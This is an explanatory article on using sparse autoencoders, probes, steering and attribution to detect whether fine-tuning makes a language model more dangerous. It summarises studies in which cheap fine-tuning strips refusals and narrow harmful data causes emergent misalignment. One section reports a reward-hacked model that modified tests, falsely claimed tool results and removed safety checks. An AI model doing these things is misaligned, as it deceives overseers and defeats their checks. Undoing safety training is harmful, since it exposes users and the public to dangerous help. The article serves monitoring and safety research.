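# Using interpretability to detect whether fine-tuning makes a language model more dangerous, and which features to track

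## Fine-tuning, features and the question about dangerous advice

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Developers use it to give a model a particular tone or specialism, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) can do the same. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) observe that adapting a model to a user's task or preferred style can compromise its safety. In a serious case, a fine-tuned model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon when the original would have refused or known too little to help.

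A developer who worries that fine-tuning has made a model more dangerous can test what the model says or check the training data. Interpretability research, the study of what a model computes internally, suggests a third method. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues asked in *Scaling Monosemanticity* whether the internal "features" they had found in one of Anthropic's Claude models could reveal harmful fine-tuning. Some researchers would now track such features, others expect simpler internal measurements to work equally well, and others would rely on behavioural tests and data checks.

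### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example prompts with the desired answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the common version that uses human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences so that it can score answers at scale. In an explainer on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Ryzhenkov and Volkov of Palisade Research say that supervised fine-tuning typically uses thousands of examples, while the human feedback method uses tens to hundreds of thousands of human preferences.

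Low-rank adapters (LoRA) make fine-tuning cheaper by reducing how many numbers are trained. The developer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 64,000, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers can still change the model's behaviour substantially. Ryzhenkov and Volkov point out that cheap methods like this already remove safety training from open-weight models efficiently.

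### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Single entries are hard to interpret. Ryzhenkov and Volkov give the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Templeton and colleagues work from two hypotheses about why. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, a particular combination of many entries. The superposition hypothesis holds that the model fits in more of these directions than the list has entries by letting them overlap slightly. If both are right, the model contains interpretable features, but researchers have to separate them from the combined activations.

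The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation x into a list f of feature strengths, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here W and b are the encoder's own weights and constants (this W has nothing to do with the LoRA matrix above), D and c are the decoder's, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the simple form that *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives, training minimises the loss

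L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

in which the first term is the reconstruction error and the second the sparsity penalty. The setting λ, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, governs the trade-off between the two.

In a toy example, the activation has two entries, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's three rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), b and c are zero, and λ is 0.1. The dot products of these rows with x are −1, −2 and 5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves f = (0, 0, 5), and the decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). One active feature reproduces the activation exactly, and the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

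The strengths (3, 4, 0) would also reproduce the activation exactly, but with a penalty of 0.7, so training favours the single feature. Setting every strength to zero would avoid the penalty but leave an error of 25. The loss therefore needs both terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reconstruction term stops the encoder from producing labels that do not preserve the activation, while the sparsity term stops it from using many small coordinates every time. If λ were 10 instead of 0.1, setting every strength to zero would give the lowest loss for this activation.

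Because of the penalty, the SAE learns to report active features as weaker than they are, which matters when comparing feature strengths. If it reports 4.95 instead of 5, the error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.495, so the total falls from 0.5 to 0.4975. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes this shrinkage as reducing the fidelity of the recovered concepts, and works with a later variant, the Top-K autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead.

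*From Approximation to Emergence* states that if two real features always occur together in the data, no objective of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This is a more awkward problem for weapons advice, because in a well-behaved chat model a dangerous request and the refusal that follows it nearly always occur together. An SAE trained mostly on such conversations might learn a single feature that combines the request and the refusal, which a monitor needs to track separately.

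Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries may miss up to 35% of it. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

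Coverage was patchy as well. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that a concept which appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of around a billion live features before it got one to itself. Specialised weapons knowledge is presumably rare in training data, so a missing feature would be weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. (The knowledge can still be there as a combination of commoner features.)

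### Probes and steering

A probe is a simpler tool. The researcher collects activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is often just a weighted sum of each activation's entries with a threshold. A probe detects only the distinction its labels mark. It doesn't need a dictionary, but someone must know in advance what to look for and collect examples of it.

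Templeton and colleagues argue that an SAE takes a lot of compute to train but only has to be trained once. A few prompts are then enough to search its millions of features, including ones nobody thought to look for. They also built quick probes by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret the directions this produced, and in most cases could not steer the model with them. This was a weak comparison because each probe had only a handful of examples, and they decline to conclude that probes are less useful in general.

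Both instruments detect correlations. Steering tests whether a feature also affects the model's output. The researcher fixes a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs, leaves unchanged the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and observes the output. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Interesting effects typically required strengths outside the natural range, and extreme strengths, such as a hundred times the maximum, typically produced gibberish. Steering therefore shows that a feature can influence behaviour, but not how much it does so at ordinary strengths.

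### Willingness and capability

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by increasing its *willingness*, which is how likely it is to help when someone asks for something dangerous, or its *capability*, which is how useful that help would be. A willing model still gives bad advice if its knowledge is poor. If a model has the knowledge but always refuses, it gives no advice unless someone trains the refusals away.

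Anthropic's May 2025 report on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 defines its CBRN-3 safety threshold by capability, specifically a model's ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people who have only a basic technical education. The clearest steering result on criminal content in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is about willingness instead. Sonnet refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, but it wrote one when researchers held a scam-email feature at ten times its maximum activation. The model received no training between the two responses, so it must already have had the skill.

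Features do not divide neatly along this line. A model needs some representation of biological weapons to discuss arms control or to recognise a request it should refuse. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about deception, distinguishing between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world".

### What Anthropic found, and what it asked

To search through millions of features, the researchers mostly gave the model a prompt on the topic of interest and looked at which features fired most strongly, with the help of labels written by another model. The strongest features often concerned grammar and punctuation, so the researchers also used sets of prompts, keeping features that fired on every prompt about the topic and dropping those that also fired on unrelated prompts. They also looked at features whose directions were close to those of known features.

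Their remaining method, attribution, ranks features by their estimated effect on the output. A model gives every candidate next token a score, and attribution estimates how much the gap between two tokens' scores would shrink if the feature were off. It multiplies the feature's strength by the overlap between the feature's direction and the gradient, which measures how sensitive the gap is to each entry of the activation. In the toy example, with a gradient of (0.2, 0.1), the overlap is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so a strength of 5 gives an attribution of 1.

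Different search methods find different features. In one example, the researchers switched features off one at a time on a question about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The ten features that mattered most included only three of the ten most active features, but eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The researchers concede that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it is a reason not to choose which features to track just by how active they are on a weapons prompt.

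The search found a feature in the largest dictionary that fires on text about developing biological weapons. In the main text, the researchers give sample passages and remark that this feature could clearly play a role in harmful behaviour, but the steering demonstration beside it is the scam email. The other finding relevant to dangerous advice came from attribution. When Sonnet refused to give instructions for making an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

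That second result complicates any simple alarm. Here a feature for harmful content was pushing the model *towards* refusal. A fine-tune that weakened it could make the model more dangerous while a dashboard of "harm features" showed a reassuring fall. A monitor therefore has to know what a feature does in this particular model as well as what it responds to. (Other researchers have looked for a single direction that governs refusal itself.)

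A feature's name can also mislead. Robert Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, worries that naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues agree that weak activations are less specific, but add that strong ones affect behaviour most. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, which is the more worrying gap if the feature is meant to serve as an alarm. A single San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so whether there is a single "bioweapons feature" may also depend on dictionary size.

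The paper says it "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. It says the existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, because the training data is full of betrayal and crime. It considers when the features activate a better question, and lists seven questions for future study. Several concern Claude's identity, values and supposed experience. Others concern what happens inside the model during jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its safeguards) or in models trained to misbehave on a hidden cue.

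This section is about the remaining two questions. One is which features "need to activate / remain inactive" for Claude to give advice on producing CBRN weapons. An example given of a possible answer is that controlling those features "provides high assurance that Claude will not give helpful advice on these topics". The other is whether researchers can use the features "to detect when fine-tuning a model increases the likelihood of undesirable behaviors".

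The CBRN question is about one model and sets a very high bar, since "high assurance" requires finding every route to the advice, including routes through features the dictionary lacks. The fine-tuning question compares two models and requires only a detectable difference. It is also worded in terms of likelihood, meaning willingness to give the advice, so it would miss a fine-tune that taught a model more about pathogens without making it more willing to share that knowledge. The comparison also assumes that a dictionary learned on the original model keeps its meaning after fine-tuning. Because of this assumption, researchers have since built dictionaries on both models at once (crosscoders).

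Stephen Casper wanted evidence that the paper's technique beats the alternatives at some practical task, according to *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a review the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the same month. Mowshowitz thought this standard was unreasonable for a paper meant to test whether the method works at all. For monitoring, though, Casper's standard seems right, because a developer screening fine-tuned models has to choose between methods. Mowshowitz also worried that once people base decisions on internal measurements, they are no longer taking a first, clean look at a model.

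Researchers have since begun to run the comparison. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, for example, trains SAEs on a model, fine-tunes it on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice, and checks which features shifted most. Kassem, Shi and colleagues wrote in *Reviving Your MNEME* (November 2025) that no general approach existed for detecting the unintended side effects of fine-tuning. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues remain unsure whether current methods of this kind are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

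## Three ways fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, add hazardous knowledge or skills, or cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes the model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Each of these should change the model's internals differently, so comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is only useful if it measures the right kind of difference.

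### Loss of refusal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on very little data can undo a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred raised it to 80%.

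The training data doesn't have to look harmful. Ten other examples contained nothing toxic and passed OpenAI's moderation tool, yet they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Ordinary data had a smaller effect. One pass over Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Ordinary data also affected some categories more than others, and malware, fraud and economic harm were consistently among the worst affected. The overall drop in refusals is therefore only a rough guide to the drop for requests about weapons.

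Two other groups soon reported similar results on larger models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained low-rank adapters on a single GPU. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

| Study | Model | Training examples | Cost | Result |
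|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | harmful answers 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | dataset withheld | under $200 | refusals 95% → 0.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | under $245 | harmful answers 6.8% → 94.9% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because one study counted refusals and the others counted harmful answers. Fine-tuning made both larger models refuse less but left their general ability roughly unchanged. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the Llama model went from 0.62 to 0.63 and GPT-4 from 0.820 to 0.813. The fine-tuned GPT-4 still initially refused six of 16 harder prompts outside its training data.

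Some early studies counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), this undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because their style of refusing can change. This problem doesn't undermine the Llama result in the table, because a person also read every answer from the fine-tuned model.

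Newer open-weight models remain vulnerable. OpenAI's gpt-oss refused almost nothing after the company's own worst-case fine-tuning, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). *TamperBench* (2026), which tests models against many kinds of tampering, reports average refusal rates after tampering of 10% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 15% for Qwen3-4B. Its highest figure for a specially defended Llama is 38%. Fine-tuning can also still weaken safety by accident. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that training on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although harmful data weakened it more. Developers of closed models can at least screen the training data. OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts after Zhan and colleagues disclosed their results, but the researchers' training examples still got through.

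Inside the model, an existing refusal feature would probably grow weaker or stop firing on harmful requests. The ten-example run on Llama updated the weights just five times, which is hardly enough to build anything new, and Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training itself makes only "relatively surface-level changes". *RefusalGuard* also supports this explanation. Its training method preserves the internal structure behind refusals, and models trained that way stayed much safer, whether they were trained on harmful data or maths problems.

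### Added capability

Fine-tuning could also teach a model hazardous facts, or skills such as planning and troubleshooting. The early refusal studies provide little evidence about this. The 340 examples used to fine-tune GPT-4 came to about 88,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, so the model had almost certainly learned whatever it knew about weapons before fine-tuning.

Training for capability would probably use far more material, and every item could be legitimate. A drug company that trains a model on microbiology papers might make it more useful to both the company's scientists and an attacker, while leaving the model's refusals unchanged.

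There is much less published evidence here than on refusals. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI treated capability as a separate problem and trained for biology and cybersecurity after removing refusals. *TamperBench* offers indirect evidence that the distinction between refusal and capability matters. After tampering, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B refused equally rarely, but the instruction-tuned version wrote better harmful answers. Some small models that seemed to resist tampering were simply less capable. Fine-tuning can also reduce capability, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues give examples of fine-tuned models whose answers are too incoherent to judge reliably for safety.

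The internal change is probably new knowledge stored in the weights, which is harder to look for than a weaker refusal. A fact affects the activations mainly when a prompt calls for it, so comparing the models on general conversation could easily miss it. A dictionary trained on the original model may also lack a feature for something that model didn't know. The fine-tuned model might even become more skilled just by using existing features better, without needing new ones.

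### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code changed its behaviour far outside coding. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unlabelled security flaw. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans.

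The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. On one set of eight questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, against almost none from the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of 48, the rate was 5.9%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, but fixed the other 48 in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, but the higher one is still repeated, for example in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), when *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

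The effect also varied by model. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. Open models showed the effect too. It also appeared in a version of the experiment that used numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, instead of code.

Betley and colleagues also ran controls, which the news site The Decoder summarises. A model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment, nor did one trained on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind it matters. Training on only 500 distinct examples had little effect.

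The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to innocent questions more often than a "jailbroken" model, one trained to comply with malicious requests. But it also refused malicious requests much more often, so it had not simply lost its refusals. It refused to give the researchers a recipe for an incendiary weapon before they had found any of the strange answers.

Later work found stronger versions of the effect. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that wrong advice in any of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, caused more misalignment than insecure code. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), from the same team, reports that rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in reinforcement learning also produced the effect. The effect was also easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code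 brought the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code back to 0% misaligned answers. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London reached 40% with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8% for a fine-tune on medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

Other replications have been less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

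Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code but about 42% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where ordinary chat made up half of each dataset, only one of six models fine-tuned on harmful advice was significantly misaligned, at 18%.

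Diluting the data may hide the problem, however. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary chat and found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they told the model to format its answers as code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mix and 25% with 90%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version of the dataset, which had not appeared to cause misalignment in the original study, and found misaligned answers when the prompts resembled the training data. An internal monitor that measured activations only on ordinary prompts would presumably miss the misalignment too.

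The usual explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character-like feature the model already had, which OpenAI's researchers call a "misaligned persona". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a similar explanation, but with a small group of directions instead of a single feature. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions *before* fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, which fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on something already in the model. Schreiber and Goldstein lean towards the view that fine-tuning instead erodes existing alignment, because models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. They acknowledge that this pattern may only reflect how sensitive those models are to fine-tuning in general.

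### Why one feature is unlikely to cover all three

If a single "danger" feature existed, emergent misalignment ought to make models much readier to help with weapons. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models after fine-tuning each on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including help with CBRN weapons, on subjects outside the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, their measure is

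Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2, a fifth of the possible increase.

CBRN help shifted the least of the eight behaviours. The worst-affected model, Ministral-3-14B, averaged 0.565 across all behaviours but only 0.176 on CBRN, where no other model exceeded 0.08. Average refusal rates also changed little, by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points. A persona feature could therefore track emergent misalignment well and still be a poor indicator of weapons advice.

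The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, showed no CBRN shift. This is weak evidence that newer models are safe, since Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have shown no shift because the adapters reached only part of its unusual architecture.

Even within emergent misalignment, a single score can miss large changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 across the models on Betley's eight questions, but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

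In a toy example, activations have three entries, and the dictionary has a refusal feature along the first, a persona feature along the second and no feature along the third. On a weapons request, the original model's activation is (5, 0, 0). Loss of refusal might change it to (1, 0, 0), emergent misalignment to (5, 3, 0) and new knowledge to (5, 0, 2). A monitor that tracks only the dictionary's features would miss the last change.

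A monitor that tracks only the refusal feature misses both the persona and the knowledge. If it also tracks the persona feature, the knowledge shows up only as a squared reconstruction error of 4. In a real model that error would be easy to overlook, because the dictionary fails to reconstruct part of the activation anyway. The most worrying fine-tune for weapons advice removes refusals and adds knowledge, which would give (1, 0, 2). On the two tracked features, it would look the same as a fine-tune that only removed refusals.

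## The case for tracking learned features

The best evidence that changes in features can warn of danger comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers used one sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They found a few features that became more active in the misaligned models and produced misaligned answers when added to the original model's activations. The leading feature also became more active in some models that still passed the standard behavioural test.

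### How OpenAI compared the models

The researchers trained their SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training, using about 136 billion tokens of text. Its dictionary has 2.1 million features, of which 64 can be active on any token. They applied this dictionary, unchanged, to the chat model before and after each fine-tune. They expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training, so a dictionary from that stage should already contain them.

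Both models process the same 44 prompts, which are open questions that might draw out a misaligned answer, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers average each feature's strength over all tokens except those in the system message (the developer's standing instructions) and then over all prompts. For feature i, the change is

Δᵢ = Zᵢ(after) − Zᵢ(before)

where Z is the average strength. They sort the features by Δ and number them by rank, so #10 is the feature with the tenth largest increase. To keep the numbering consistent, they averaged the increases over nine misaligned models, eight of which they had trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.

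A large increase doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment. The researchers therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then tried 15 strengths for each and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This gave a final list of ten features. Subtracting the same features from the misaligned models made them less misaligned, which is further evidence that the features cause misalignment.

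The researchers interpreted the features only after that, mainly by examining the texts that activate them most strongly. Feature #10 responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, to jailbreak prompts. It is especially sensitive to jailbreaks that give the model a new, lawless personality. When one of these jailbreaks and one ordinary prompt are picked at random, the feature's peak activation is higher on the jailbreak 96% of the time. Steering GPT-4o with this feature makes it answer like a comic-book villain, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction.

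The features also give some idea of what kind of misbehaviour to expect. Steering with the toxic persona feature increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature does produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction more strongly than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they give more absurd answers. However, no fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature.

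### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and we compare it with the original on two prompts of two tokens each. The persona feature's strengths on the four tokens are 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 in the original model, an average of 0.2. In the fine-tuned model they are 0.4, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.4, an average of 1.2, so the change is +1.0. The same calculation for three other features gives this table.

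| Feature (invented data) | Before | After | Change | Misaligned answers when added to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 1.0 | 4.0 | +3.0 | 0% |
| Toxic persona | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.0 | 30% |
| Sarcasm | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 12% |
| Helpful assistant | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0% |

Ranking by change puts medical terms first, although that feature only reflects the subject of the training data. Steering rules it out, and comparison with a second model fine-tuned on *good* medical advice would also help to do so. If medical terms also rose by 3.0 in the second model but the persona rose by only 0.1, subtracting the second model's changes from the first's would leave 0 for medical terms and 0.9 for the persona.

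OpenAI's first study concentrated on features that became more active after fine-tuning. Its December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The helpful-assistant feature, which fires most strongly at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, fell furthest. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent. Many features of this kind caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model, so they seem to protect against misalignment without being its usual cause. It would be useful to monitor both groups, because an increase in a villain feature and a decrease in an assistant feature are separate pieces of evidence.

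### How well the leading feature works as an alarm

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the synthetic advice and code datasets. It also reports that the top features could classify a model accurately from its activations on a single prompt. Prompts meant to elicit misalignment worked better than unrelated instructions. A check that needs one prompt and no grading of answers would take very little compute, even across thousands of fine-tuned models.

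Perfect separation is less impressive here because the models' behaviour already separated them. The more interesting experiment mixed good and bad data, keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples and varying the bad share. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared on the 44 prompts once a quarter of the data was bad. With insecure code, it took three quarters. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially with 5% bad data, when the behavioural score was still 0%.

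This early rise may have been advance warning of a problem that would only exist with more bad data, or the models may already have been misaligned in situations that the 44 prompts did not cover. The second explanation is plausible because Dubiński and colleagues found such hidden misalignment. Either explanation favours the feature over the standard test. A better behavioural test might reduce this advantage, because as the share of bad code rose, a test for insecure code moved above its baseline before the broader tests did.

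Reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, is a harder test because the researchers did not use it to choose the feature. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on tests, for example by modifying them. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest answers. Further tests found that the model more often claimed to have results from tools it could not use, removed safety checks to finish a task, and made up facts about events after its training data ended.

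The toxic persona feature signaled a problem here but did not fully explain it. Steering with it did not increase the false claims about tools, but steering with a separate "deception" feature did. The researchers found that feature when they repeated the whole comparison for reward hacking. A developer tracking only feature #10 would have had reason to investigate but would not have known what to look for.

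The toxic persona feature also remained informative after the researchers tried to repair the model trained on insecure code. Further training on correct health advice cut the model's misalignment score to 0.5%, but the feature's activation fell without returning to its original level. This model was also more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code, so the remaining activation may have reflected a fault that the misalignment score no longer showed.

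The toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones on the synthetic datasets, but it missed some misalignment that followed training on human-written data. After five to ten training steps on datasets of human code, maths or general answers, GPT-4o began to give some misaligned answers, even when the data was harmless. The feature was not very active in these models. The researchers think this is a different effect, because the misalignment was closely tied to incoherence and fell below 1% once they excluded the more incoherent models. That explanation is reasonable, but dangerous advice from a slightly incoherent model can still harm a user.

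### The replication in open models

OpenAI's dictionary and models are private, so the result needed checking on models that others can inspect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice from the same field. They then ranked features by the difference between the two copies, which removes much of the effect of the subject matter. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

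Similar kinds of features rose in all four models: jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role play. Features for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. But most of the 200 features that changed most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like prompt structure. The researchers used the labels to pick about 30 promising features per model, then steered with them. A fifth of these features induced misalignment, and all of those were in the middle layers.

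The strongest feature was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3. Adding it to a well-behaved fine-tune made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful fine-tunes had produced. Llama and Qwen had the fewest effective features, but three of Llama's four and one of Qwen's matched features that Arditi and Chen had found in 2025 using a different selection method.

Steering hard enough with almost anything might break a model's good behaviour, so Vetter and colleagues ran a control. For each model, they sampled 50 random features from the same top 200 and found the highest misalignment rate each feature could produce while keeping incoherence at or below 10%. The table gives the averages for the three models they tested this way.

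| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the same top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The labels clearly help, but the averages are low because about four in five of the labelled features did nothing. A monitor that raised an alarm over every sinister-sounding label would therefore often be wrong. The size of a feature's increase had no correlation with how well the feature steered in any of the models.

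A developer screening a customer's fine-tuned model can compare it with the original model, but has no version trained the same way on harmless data. In Arditi and Chen's Llama experiment, training on good medical advice also strengthened the misalignment features, though less than bad advice did. An alarm that compares only with the original model would therefore need a threshold above the increase that harmless training causes.

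### Ranking by attribution

If a large increase in a feature is weak evidence of cause, it may be better to rank features by their estimated effect on the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, using a model that had learned to give wrong health information. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one aligned, and estimated how much each feature's presence in the prompt's activations favoured the misaligned answer.

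The estimate extends the attribution method that Templeton and colleagues used. Let a be the activation on a prompt token, ā the model's average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ the direction of feature i. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the misaligned answer, where a lower loss means that the model finds the answer more probable, and let g′ be the same gradient for the aligned answer. The difference in attribution is then

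Aᵢ = −((g − g′) · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

averaged over tokens and pairs. The first factor measures how strongly the feature would favour the misaligned answer per unit of strength. The second measures how far the feature is above its usual level, so a powerful feature that isn't active gets no credit.

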